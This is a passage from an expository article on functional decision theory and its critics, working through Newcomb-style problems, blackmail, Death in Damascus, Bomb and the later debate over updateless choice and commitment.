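When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that box B is probably empty, although she can see that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this is a delusion, because she uses the imagined world only to make her choice and would still say, if asked, that the box contains $1,000,000. But the result depends entirely on leaving out what she has seen. Their formula for this case includes the condition OBS = full, though they ignore it in their arithmetic. If they applied it, the comparison would again be $1,001,000 against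 $1,000,000, and she would take both boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that this problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's. The driver provides a rescue worth $1,000,000 if she predicts that the passenger will give up $1,000 once safe. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because the pile of money is vivid in one case and the passenger owes a debt to a rescuer in the other. The shared structure is a good reason to treat the two cases alike, but it doesn't show which way to treat them, because someone could equally conclude that the hitchhiker shouldn't pay.

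The value of *q* makes no difference in this problem, but such a guess can matter in others. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, but that they calculate with single actions for simplicity. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents. It also matters in the coin problem that exposed the flaw in UDT 1.0. Under the equation above, an agent who sees heads sets only her answer to heads, so a wrong guess about her answer to tails can mislead her in the same way.

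### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail problem, a blackmailer has a secret whose publication would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the secret unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent learns by letter that the program is running.

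CDT and EDT agents pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, which makes these agents good targets. Both kinds of agent would have paid beforehand for a contract that forced them to refuse.

An FDT agent sets her output on receiving the letter. Let *e* be the probability that the blackmailer mistakes someone who would refuse for someone who would pay. If the agent's output is "pay", she always gets the letter and always loses $1,000. If her output is "refuse", she gets the letter with probability *e*, and her average loss is *e* × $1,000,000. Refusing is therefore better if

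*e* × $1,000,000 < $1,000,

which means an error rate below 0.1%. At 0.09%, the first rate that Yudkowsky and Soares consider, refusing costs $900 on average, so she refuses. They go on to say that she would pay if the rate were 0.011%, but this doesn't fit their own payoffs, since refusing would then cost only $110. They presumably meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100.

An FDT agent therefore refuses blackmail only if the blackmailer's error rate is below the price divided by the damage. If the blackmailer asked for only $10, that threshold would be 0.001%. With a price of $1,000 and an error rate of 0.09%, an agent who refuses will still occasionally receive a letter. Under FDT she should refuse even then, although she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that paying would prevent a $1,000,000 loss.

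### Three arguments for acting as if committed

Yudkowsky and Soares support these verdicts with an argument from precommitment. CDT and EDT agents would both commit themselves to taking one transparent box if warned about the problem early enough. They argue that if it is rational to commit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. An agent who does so gets the benefit of commitment without foresight or a contract. A causal decision theorist can reject the second step, since signing a contract affects what the predictor does, while leaving $1,000 behind later does not. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a correct theory of choice should endorse its own use. A CDT agent who could rewrite herself would stop using CDT for future predictions, though she would keep using it for predictions already made.

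Their argument from the value of information starts from the common view in economics that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. EDT departs far from this. By the sums above, an EDT agent expects $990,000 if box B is opaque and $11,000 if it is transparent, so she would pay a great deal not to see inside. An FDT agent expects $990,000 with an opaque box and $990,010 with a transparent one. Seeing inside is worth $10 to her because she can take the $1,000 in the rare cases when the predictor has wrongly left box B empty.

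According to Yudkowsky and Soares, both of these arguments get their force from a third, that FDT agents end up with more utility. They write that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if the correct theory were one that left her worse off. Defenders of CDT often answer that taking both boxes "dominates" taking one, meaning that it is better whatever the boxes contain. This comparison holds the contents of the boxes fixed, as a CDT agent does when she evaluates her options. An FDT agent instead holds fixed the link between her output and the prediction, and by that standard taking both boxes is worse. So the dominance argument begs the question by assuming CDT's standard.

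The argument from utility has a similar problem. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a referee's report that he published on his blog, notes that which agents do better depends on how one measures success. Among people already looking at a full box, those who follow CDT leave with more. FDT agents do better only if the measure also counts how often each kind of agent sees a full box. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares conflate two questions, which decision procedure it is best to have and which act is right. A causal decision theorist can agree that it is good to be someone who cooperates and still hold that cooperating is the wrong act. The best procedure to have also depends on what the world is like, since it would be bad to be an FDT agent in a place where people burn FDT agents at the stake.

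In comments on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski, a researcher sympathetic to the theory, made the claim that FDT agents get more utility more precise. In his view, an agent does best if her policy has the highest expected utility by the prior that defines the problem. MacAskill objected with the example of someone whose prior was that she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but who has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. Choosing by her prior seems to get her the wrong sandwich. Demski answered that the best policy by her prior is to take whichever she turns out to like, so an agent who chooses policies this way can still use what she learns if her policy takes it into account. His definition gives the claim a clear meaning, but only for people who already accept that an agent should judge her choices from the prior.

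### Which problems are fair

No theory can win every time, because someone could reward only agents who follow EDT, or only agents who choose whichever action comes first alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory. They also claim that, as far as they know, FDT is reflectively stable in fair problems, meaning that an FDT agent would not choose to replace her decision theory. Even after receiving the blackmailer's letter, she would not want to switch to CDT, even briefly, because she calculates that agents who would switch at that point are worth blackmailing.

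The restriction clearly excludes a mind reader who pays people for following EDT, or one who pays them for what they would do in some other problem. Newcomb's problem is supposed to pass, because the predictor responds to whether the agent takes one box, not to why she does. The transparent version also passes only if "behaviour" includes things the agent never does, since an agent who finds box B empty has lost the $1,000,000 because of how she would have responded to a full one.

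Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that they can't state the restriction exactly. They imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, so the problem looks fair, but the original FDT agent is always punished, while others may escape. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to compare this agent with a CDT agent who faces a copy of himself, but they have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

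Schwarz questions what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT agents will often do better. If it means causal dependence, a defender of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the payoff depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't affect. He concludes that FDT wins only on a reading of "fair" made to suit it. This seems right as things stand, because the claim that FDT wins in fair problems is too close to the claim that subjunctive dependence is the kind that matters for one to support the other.

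Two later proposals avoid the word. Demski suggests using single-player games in extensive form, trees of choices and chance events with a payoff at the end of every branch. Such a tree can't record which theory the player follows, so it can't represent an unfair problem, and the best policy under the tree's probabilities is always well defined. He concedes that it leaves out other players and uncertainty about logic, both of which FDT was meant to handle. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) measures a theory by what would happen if someone made a whole population follow it, for instance through education. This is the kind of general measure that Yudkowsky and Soares said they wanted. Sjölander proves that, under certain assumptions, the optimal theory by this measure is a new one, personal decision theory, in which agents maximize a subjective model of their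 own counterfactual utility.

### Death's appointment book

Levinstein and Soares (2020) brought FDT to a leading philosophy journal with *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They argue from cases in which they think CDT plainly fails, including one in which the best act is causally dominated. Soares and Levinstein (2017) had already worked through the cases in a conference version with the same title.

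Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He predicts perfectly, and yesterday he wrote in his appointment book where she would be. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Escaping death is worth $1,000 to her. Under CDT, if she expects to stay, she thinks Death will be in Damascus, so she prefers to flee. If she expects to flee, she prefers to stay. Her preference reverses even though her goals are the same and she has learned only what she intends to do. In Joyce's version of CDT, she settles at a 50.05% probability of staying, where the two options look equally good. Soares and Levinstein assume that she then tosses a mental coin that Death can predict, so she dies either way, and nearly half the time she has also paid $1 to flee. An FDT agent recognises that Death will be wherever she goes, so she stays in Damascus and saves the $1.

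In a variant by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, fleeing is free and someone offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict how the coin will land, so using it would give her a 50% chance of survival, and without it she is certain to die. A CDT agent turns it down because she treats Death's location as independent of her choice. She therefore always expects at least one of the two cities to be worth $500 or more, and the coin to be worth $499 after its price.

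Soares and Levinstein expect that some version of CDT might handle the coin case, so they add a third destination, Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she talks to the gods, which is worth $500 to her after the cost of the climb. If she climbs it and survives, she loses $1. Wherever Death is, a CDT agent sees a better option than climbing. If he is in Aleppo, for example, she could stay in Damascus and gain $1,000. So she goes to one of the cities, where Death is waiting, and gets nothing. An FDT agent climbs the mountain and gets $500.

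EDT agents do just as well in all three cases, so Soares and Levinstein use a letter about termites to separate FDT from EDT. There is a rumour that the agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether it is true and writes to her in only two cases: the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and she won't pay. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying would be proof that the house is sound, but paying doesn't get rid of any termites. If the probability of an infestation is *t*, a policy of refusing loses *t* × $1,000,000 on average, and a policy of paying loses (1 − *t*) × $1,000 more. An EDT agent can see this before the letter comes and would commit to refusing, so she is dynamically inconsistent here too. FDT and CDT agents both refuse.

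Schwarz doubts that any of this would persuade an opponent. He says that most defenders of CDT don't agree that it gets the Damascus cases wrong, and that defenders of EDT have their own replies. The cases do show that FDT gives a different set of answers from either theory.

### Supposing that a function gave a different output

If a function outputs "one box" for a certain input, that is a mathematical fact. An FDT agent who asks what would happen if the function output "two boxes" instead is therefore supposing something impossible, much like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible, and there is no generally accepted theory of how to reason with them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Ideally, they say, the theory would have an operator that updates *P* to represent any given logical statement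 as true, but it isn't clear how to define one. They instead assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on what. CDT agents need a graph too, but Pearl has explained how to work out causes from observation and experiment, and no one has done the same for subjunctive dependence.

They argue that the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what follows from unproved conjectures, and an FDT agent needs to consider only a narrow range of counterpossibles, those about how predictions of her would change. But the comparison with conjectures is weaker than it looks, because a mathematician doesn't yet know whether the conjecture is true. An FDT agent is supposed to be almost certain that she will take one box, and she still has to consider what would happen if her function gave a different output.

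Schwarz notes that when mathematicians suppose something false, they derive a contradiction, and from a contradiction everything follows. An agent who reasons this way will conclude that if her function output "two boxes", box B would be both empty and full. He also suspects that her revised probabilities would break the laws of probability, because she would be certain of both basic arithmetic and something it rules out. In that case, Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't use Joyce's theorem, as they claim to, to derive expected utility maximization from simpler rules about preference. It is also unclear whether a function that gave a different output for this problem would keep its outputs for other problems. If it wouldn't, the agent might choose an act because a different act would be beneficial in a different situation.

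Schwarz wonders why the agent has to suppose anything impossible when she could ask what would happen if she were the kind of agent who takes one box. Such agents certainly could exist. Kocurek develops this idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. "My decision function" can refer to one particular function, or to whichever function the agent happens to have. On the second reading, its output could have been different, because she could have had a different function. The two readings differ unless she is certain which function she runs. People almost never are, but an AI agent with access to its own source code might be.

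Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks that this reading still gives FDT's usual answers in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Damascus. This seems less secure for the twins, because if the agent had had a different function, a predictor who studied her would have found it, but her twin might not have had it too. For agents who do know their own function, Kocurek proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's symbols mean. The theorist can then state the laws of probability in ordinary logic without contradiction, which answers one of Schwarz's worries. Kocurek leaves open which changes of meaning are reasonable in a given case.

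Demski thinks the problem would be serious enough to reject the theory if any rival could avoid it, but he doesn't think one can. A CDT agent that is a deterministic computer program will output only one action, so it too is considering something impossible when it considers the others. Schwarz had already rejected a similar charge by Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing that a CDT agent only has to imagine a possible situation in which her decision function, whatever it may be in that situation, outputs a different act. If that answer works for CDT, Kocurek's reading lets defenders of FDT give much the same one.

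### Whether two things run the same function

MacAskill also raises an objection that would stand even if someone solved the problem of counterpossibles. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If "−" means the same there as here, the calculator works out each sum and then reverses the sign, but if it means the opposite, the calculator runs the same function as ours in a different notation. He thinks no fact beyond the physical processes and our interpretations of them settles which function it "really" runs. The same would apply to an agent and a predictor who simulates her, so whether the agent should take one box or two would depend on how we interpret the predictor's symbols.

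Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's function. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. On the most natural reading, MacAskill says, an FDT agent would treat that as a mere correlation and take both boxes, although much of the appeal of taking one box doesn't depend on how the predictor works. He then imagines a series of cases that begins with a lesion and ends with a full predictor, each slightly more like an agent than the last. Somewhere along the series, a tiny physical change would switch the right answer under FDT from two boxes to one.

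Demski would willingly take two boxes against some weak predictors, and treats the rest as requirements for a future theory to meet. On the sudden switch, he points out that any agent who maximizes expected utility will change her choice when a small change makes another option better. This reply works if subjunctive dependence comes in degrees, because the value of taking one box would then fall smoothly until the two options were equally good. If dependence is all or nothing, the tiny change could make a difference of a great deal of money. A theory with degrees of dependence would need a measure of how similar two functions are, and Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that they don't have one.

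As for the calculators, Demski thinks we need facts about which computations are running for other purposes too, such as judging whether an organism is suffering. He adds that an agent's probabilities are also subjective, and nobody rejects expected utility for that reason, though he grants that more indeterminacy is worse than less. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a post on LessWrong, repeats the argument about the foreign calculator, and a reader replies that people do make decisions based on their beliefs about how others decide.

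FDT's equation doesn't determine which graph of a problem is right, so much currently depends on judgement. In a case from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. Soares and Levinstein say there are several ways to model this under FDT. They choose one in which being a psychopath consists in how one would act, so whether she is a psychopath depends on her decision function, and she doesn't press the button. They note that one could instead treat psychopathy as a condition that partly controls her actions, as a lesion would.

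### Ignoring observations and sharing a function

FDT differs from CDT both in what the agent intervenes on and in what she does with her observations, and it is easy to credit one change with the effects of the other. MacDermott and colleagues separate them by classifying theories in two ways. A theory is evidential, causal or functional according to how the agent connects her choice to the rest of the world. It is also either "updateful", if she first conditions on what she has observed, or "updateless", if she chooses a rule for responding to observations without conditioning on any. This gives six theories, with these results:

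| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

When the boxes are transparent, all three updateless theories recommend leaving the $1,000 behind, and all three updateful theories recommend taking it. Updateless CDT recommends leaving it without relying on subjunctive dependence, because the agent's rule for responding to a full box is one of the causes of the prediction. Subjunctive dependence matters in the case of the twins, where neither agent's rule causally influences the other's.

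MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It gives the same answers as FDT in all three problems, and they expect the two to differ only in cases that philosophers suspect are ill-defined, such as the smoking lesion. An agent can learn what she needs to use updateless EDT by observing which rules go with which results. But they say no one can yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent would discover what depends on her function.

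If they are right, the problems about counterpossibles and foreign calculators don't undermine the claim that an agent can stick to her plans without binding herself. That claim rests on her willingness to choose as though she had not seen what she has seen, which FDT requires of her, as earlier updateless theories did.

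## Whether to follow a plan that now does harm: the dispute since 2018

An agent who chooses as though she had not seen her evidence will sometimes follow a plan she knows will hurt her. In most of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, she gives up $1,000 and is otherwise safe or rich. Since 2018, critics have described cases in which she gives up far more or has nothing left to gain. Defenders have answered in several ways, and by 2026 some people thought the two camps had been asking different questions.

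### One dollar to a blackmailer

Suppose someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet in return for a single payment of $1. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers seldom target people who refuse. Schwarz asks how that could matter to someone who has already received the demand, since she can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

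He added that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, so even an FDT agent might be blackmailed. The victim is also certain that nothing similar will ever happen again, so refusing can't earn her a useful reputation.

Whether the FDT agent pays depends on how often the blackmailer is wrong, as in the mechanical blackmail problem. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if the error rate is below one in a million. In 2022 a reader complained that Schwarz had overlooked this and that an FDT agent would pay a less reliable blackmailer. Schwarz agreed that she might, but his objection requires only one possible blackmailer reliable enough for her to refuse.

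Schwarz admitted that the case isn't much of an objection by itself. He finds it insane to refuse, Yudkowsky and Soares find it irrational to pay, and neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. But the case bears on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who have received the demand, CDT agents lose $1 and FDT agents lose everything, although FDT agents receive fewer demands over their lives. Schwarz accepts that it makes sense to compare whole lives, as an engineer would when building an agent to get as much utility as possible. But he thinks, though he couldn't prove this either, that a better test of a theory is how well its followers do across a wide range of problems, "no matter how these problems came about".

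One of his readers suggested a less dramatic case, which Schwarz tidied up. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that before paying, she read the FDT paper and worked out that an FDT agent would return the $9, which amused her so much that she paid him $20 instead of $10. Fred loses nothing by refusing, but under FDT he should hand over the $9, because being left with $11 is better than having been paid $10. The case has the same structure as the transparent boxes, but the money has been in Fred's wallet since Monday, so keeping it seems less greedy.

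In another of Schwarz's cases, the earlier choice was made by the agent's father. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't", he might never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Under FDT he should therefore have children, which leaves him with a much worse life than a CDT agent who stays childless. One reader replied that the father's choice can't have been the same, because the father's own existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz answered that the man needs only a reason to believe it was the same. Another reader objected that the comparison is uneven, since the CDT agent has better options: he can stay childless without putting his own existence in doubt.

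### A bomb in plain view

MacAskill turned this kind of complaint into a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. It says that when someone has no uncertainty about the state of the world or the utility of each action, "the decision-maker should choose the action that maximises utility". She has nothing to average over, so she doesn't need a theory of expected utility. Some people hold that nobody should ever be completely certain of any fact about the world. MacAskill replies that a person is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

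In his example, called Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would choose. If the predictor expected the agent to take Right, she put a bomb in Left; otherwise she left that box empty. The predictor made mistakes only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life, but she is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will have predicted any of her later choices.

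CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent reasons that if her function's output were "Left", the simulation would have given the same output and the box would be empty, so she takes Left and burns. Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted this kind of result. In a passage MacAskill quotes, they write that their agent takes whichever action does best across the situations she imagines, even if she does badly in the one she is actually in.

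Seen from before the prediction, her choice is easy to defend. Let *D* be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. If her policy is to take Left, she meets a bomb only when the predictor makes a mistake, and her average loss is *D*/10²⁴. If her policy is to take Right, she pays $100 almost every time. Left is therefore better if

*D*/10²⁴ < $100,

which means that *D* is less than $10²⁶. That is roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. Someone who puts an even higher price on avoiding such a death, or refuses to put any price on it, should take Right under FDT as well. But anyone who drives across town to save $100 accepts a much larger risk of dying than one in 10²⁴.

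A defender of CDT accepts this sum, and would commit to taking Left if she could do so before the prediction. But she denies that the sum matters to an agent who is looking at the bomb. It averages over 10²⁴ cases, and the agent knows she is in the single bad one, where she loses *D* by taking Left and $100 by taking Right. So the two sides agree about the value of each policy and each act, but disagree about which of these values the agent should use to choose.

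In the comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski compared the agent to a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and then complains that it doesn't look rational any more. The comparison seems unfair, because the gambler can't do anything about his loss once the dice have fallen. The agent hasn't yet taken a box, so she is more like a gambler who has lost but could still leave without paying.

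Another commenter, who worked at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, described a bet of that kind. A good predictor bets $2 against someone's $1 on a fair coin, and either side can refuse to pay after losing. The predictor pays only if he predicts that the other person would have paid too. Someone who would pay expects to gain 50 cents. But a follower of Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after losing, so the predictor won't pay her when she wins, and the favourable bet is worth nothing to her. As in counterfactual mugging, though, a person who has just lost gets nothing for paying.

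Several readers pointed out that the hitchhiker also violates Guaranteed Payoffs if she pays once she is safe in the city. The principle therefore can't settle the dispute, because anyone who thinks she should pay has already rejected it. Bomb is more useful as a test of how far such people will follow that view. One reader suspected that the horror of the example distorts their answers, since most people wouldn't press a button that gave them $100 and had a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning them to death. He suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Left is then the better policy whenever the predictor's error rate is below about 9%. Taking Left no longer looks insane, but an agent who can see the fine still pays $900 more than she would by taking Right.

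*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an attack on FDT that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published in June 2026, adds a case in which the agent received the benefit thirty years earlier. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and simulates whether each person, thirty years after waking, would painfully cut off a leg for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time, and he wakes only the people he expects to do it. If someone values waking up slightly more than her leg, the policy of cutting it off is better, so under FDT she should do it. As with the hitchhiker, someone saved her because of what she would later give up, but here nobody gains when she gives it up. People who think the hitchhiker should pay because she owes the driver something can therefore consistently refuse to cut off a leg, but people who think she should pay because drivers rescue those who pay cannot.

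### How the agent came to be there

Demski's main reply to Bomb was that nobody should pose a decision problem without a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". He would judge agents by how they do across the whole construction. In Bomb, this includes the predictor and her error rate, so a fair assessment has to count the cases in which an agent with a policy of taking Left finds no bomb. If MacAskill had described only the bomb and the $100 charge, without a predictor, a CDT or EDT agent would see no relevant difference, but an FDT agent would see a completely different problem and take Right. Schwarz takes the opposite approach and deliberately ignores how problems came about.

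In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski made the demand more formal. A decision-point consists of an agent's beliefs, values and available actions at some moment. A decision problem takes a whole decision procedure as input, runs it at one or more decision-points, and returns an outcome with a utility. A problem can include a predictor, because he can run the procedure to see what it would do. But he can't read its code, so this definition excludes unfair problems, as Demski's game trees did.

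On this definition, some agents can't face some scenarios. For example, the smoking lesion problem includes statistics about who smokes, but an agent who knows she follows CDT knows she will smoke, so she can't believe those statistics apply to her. Demski thinks it is unfair to fault an agent for a choice based on false information. He concludes that UDT is optimal for anyone who agrees to judge decision procedures by their average performance on a problem. Schwarz and MacAskill don't think this settles which act is rational.

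Another reply to Bomb depends on how the predictor works. The predictor ran a simulation of the agent, and if the simulated agent also saw a bomb and a note, the real agent may be unable to tell whether she is real or simulated. Wei Dai noticed that MacAskill hadn't specified what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty Left box, she will take Left, so a real agent who finds a bomb knows that the predictor has made a mistake. Dai says that even a UDT agent then takes Right. The two sides disagree only if the simulated agent sees a bomb. In that case the agent might be in the simulation, and by choosing Left she might be keeping the bomb out of the real box.

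Whether this is a good reason to take Left depends on how likely she is to be the simulation, which depends in turn on what she is going to do. Suppose she cares about the real agent either way, and sets her credences by how often the simulation and the real agent would each see a bomb. If she is sure to take Left, the simulation always sees a bomb but the real agent sees one only once in 10²⁴ cases, so she is almost certainly the simulation and should take Left. If she is sure to take Right, both see a bomb almost every time, so she has about a 50% chance of being real. She should then take Right, because taking Left would carry far too high a risk of burning to death for the sake of $100. The argument therefore supports whichever choice she had already settled on. The absentminded driver had a similar difficulty, because his credence about which exit he had reached depended on his plan.

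Bentham's Bulldog answers that he can't be the simulation, because he is conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. But a simulation that predicts him accurately would presumably reason the same way and wrongly conclude that it is real, so it isn't clear how far he can trust his own conclusion. A better answer is that predictors needn't run simulations. When a reader suggested that the blackmail victim might be hypothetical, Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

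### A later self as another person

In 2015 the philosopher Brian Hedden gave a general account of rationality that supports the critics. On this account, called time-slice rationality, what is rational for someone at a given moment depends only on her state at that moment. Anthony DiGiovanni uses the idea against updateless theories. He treats the person who thinks about the transparent boxes in advance and the person who later sees inside them as two decision-makers who mostly share their values but have different evidence. In his view, neither has to accept the other's point of view. If they end up worse off than they could have been, that results from two agents' choices, which neither agent fully controlled.

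Suppose the earlier self is deciding whether to form an intention to leave the $1,000 behind. If forming this intention fixes what the later self will do, DiGiovanni thinks the earlier self should form it, and time-slice rationality is enough to explain why. If it doesn't, the later self still has a decision to make. In his view the intention doesn't oblige her to do anything, just as one person's support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

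This may seem to prove too much, since people always act a little after they decide. DiGiovanni answers that usually either they have learned nothing relevant in between, or their intention has already settled what they will do. He also accepts that people can nudge their later selves. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym finds it easier to carry on than to go home, and someone who has promised to keep a secret will probably feel guilty about telling it. But he struggles to imagine psyching himself up to take one box, then seeing both boxes open and feeling worse about taking both.

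The later self also wants the $1,000,000. DiGiovanni answers that she can see whether it is there, and nothing she does now will make it more likely to be there. One could object that she is choosing a policy, and that the policy of taking one box earns more. He replies that it earns more only if we use the probabilities from before she looked, so the objection assumes what it is meant to prove. He is right, but he also assumes that an agent should judge success from her present point of view, which his opponents reject.

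DiGiovanni tests the idea of separate selves on a question by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the desert, the hitchhiker would gladly set up a bomb that would blow off her arm in the city unless she paid. Carlsmith asks why she shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni replies with a story about the hitchhiker's mother, who values her daughter's survival as much as the daughter does. The mother meets the hitchhiker and the driver in the city, and the driver, who is too frail to hurt anyone, demands that the mother burn $5. It would be odd to ask why she doesn't just burn it.

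The mother's case differs from the passenger's because the driver never tried to predict what the mother would do. The cases would be parallel if he had rescued the daughter because he foresaw that her mother would burn the $5. The mother should then burn it under FDT and keep it under CDT, just as the passenger should pay her fare under FDT and refuse under CDT. Under FDT, the choice matters because the rescue depended on it, whether the daughter or the mother makes it. An FDT agent can therefore agree that her later self is a separate decision-maker and still pay. The analogy does undermine the simpler argument that the passenger should pay because the plan was her own.

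People usually treat their own promises differently from other people's, and a later self has habits and memories that the earlier self helped form. But the hitchhiker's problem excludes honesty as a motive, and DiGiovanni can count strong habits as a way of binding oneself. These differences explain why people often keep to their plans, but they don't give a reason to do so to someone who doesn't already feel inclined to.

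One of DiGiovanni's readers asked whether there could be a time-slice version of FDT, whose followers would use everything they had observed. MacDermott and colleagues call this theory updateful FDT. Time-slice rationality is therefore an objection to setting observations aside, and someone who accepts it can still cooperate with her twin.

### Good dispositions and rational acts

MacAskill thinks a causal decision theorist can have most of what makes FDT attractive. He proposes a "global" version of CDT, which evaluates acts, dispositions, rules and anything else by how much utility each can be expected to cause. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the wrong act even if the disposition to cooperate is a good one, for example because other people can tell what sort of person someone is, or give more chances to cooperate to those who have done so before. He would say similar things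 about blackmail and the hitchhiker. Someone who pays the driver acts irrationally, but from a disposition that it was rational to have.

Under global CDT, a disposition works like Ulysses's rope. It makes the agent carry out the plan, but when the time comes she has no reason to be glad of it and would drop it if she could. Her behaviour is consistent over time, but her preferences aren't. A disposition also has to be in place early enough to cause the benefit. In Bomb the predictor is long dead, so an agent who acquires the disposition today to take Left gains nothing by it.

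Schwarz would change what the agent wants. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined along with her blackmailer than submit, so she refuses without going against her preferences, and blackmailers who know this leave her alone. For a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares about other people. Changing what the agent wants makes her preferences consistent as well as her behaviour. The reader who had raised the blackmailer's error rate objected that this proposal blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and her strategies. Another problem is that a proud agent may refuse even a blackmailer who threatens people at random, whereas an FDT agent would pay that blackmailer the $1.

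Bentham's Bulldog, like MacAskill, distinguishes beneficial dispositions from rational ones. He grants that it is better to be someone who doesn't give in to blackmail, but says that once the demand has come, the rational thing is to pay. In his view, decision theory is about which acts are rational, and how to program an AI is a separate question. In the discussion that followed, one reader defended CDT against the charge that its followers can't make themselves trustworthy. The reader argued that if an agent can decide to follow FDT before anyone predicts her, that decision is itself a way of binding herself, and a CDT agent would make it. On this argument, it is unfair to allow FDT's followers this option while denying CDT's followers every means of binding themselves.

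In July 2026, Elias Schmied built a proposal around that option. In *Reframing LessWrong-style Decision Theory as "Commitment Theory"*, he suggests that people should commit themselves now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He calls this the "great commitment" and says that someone who makes it will act just like an FDT agent. Decision theory would then cover which choices are rational, and commitment theory would cover how people should force their future selves to be irrational, so nobody would have to claim that burning to death is rational. Schmied also rewrites Bomb so that the predictor explicitly predicts what the agent will do on seeing a bomb, and he replaces the $100 charge with hours of cleaning up glitter. In his version, the agent weeps and looks for a way out before taking Left out of loyalty to her past self.

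Schmied thinks that people can make such a commitment, much as they can get up early because they told themselves to the night before. Some of his readers doubted this. One would give up a few hundred dollars for a past self but would not burn to death for one. Another wrote a different ending in which the agent sees the bomb and concludes that the predictor knew her commitment was weaker than she had thought. That inference is sensible because, given the error rate, almost everyone who sees the bomb is going to take Right, so an agent who feels sure of her own commitment should suspect that she is mistaken about it. DiGiovanni similarly worries that people who mistake their intentions for commitments will bear the burdens of commitment without getting the benefits.

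Yudkowsky rejected the proposal, replying that a CDT agent who makes a general commitment becomes what he calls "Son-of-CDT", an agent who differs from an FDT agent and loses every race to commit first. The two agents respond differently to predictions made before the commitment. Schmied answered that this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough to tell the two kinds of agent apart. This answer is plausible for people today, but it doesn't cover Bomb if the agent commits after the predictor has run the simulation.

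Separating the two questions leaves much less to argue about. Schwarz, MacAskill, DiGiovanni and Bentham's Bulldog all accept that it can be good to be the kind of agent who refuses blackmailers. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schmied's proposal, concludes that CDT and FDT are both right. He thinks CDT is about which act is rational, FDT is about which decision-making algorithm is rational, and Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm doesn't always output the rational act. He compares this to the conflict between judging acts by their consequences and judging rules by theirs.

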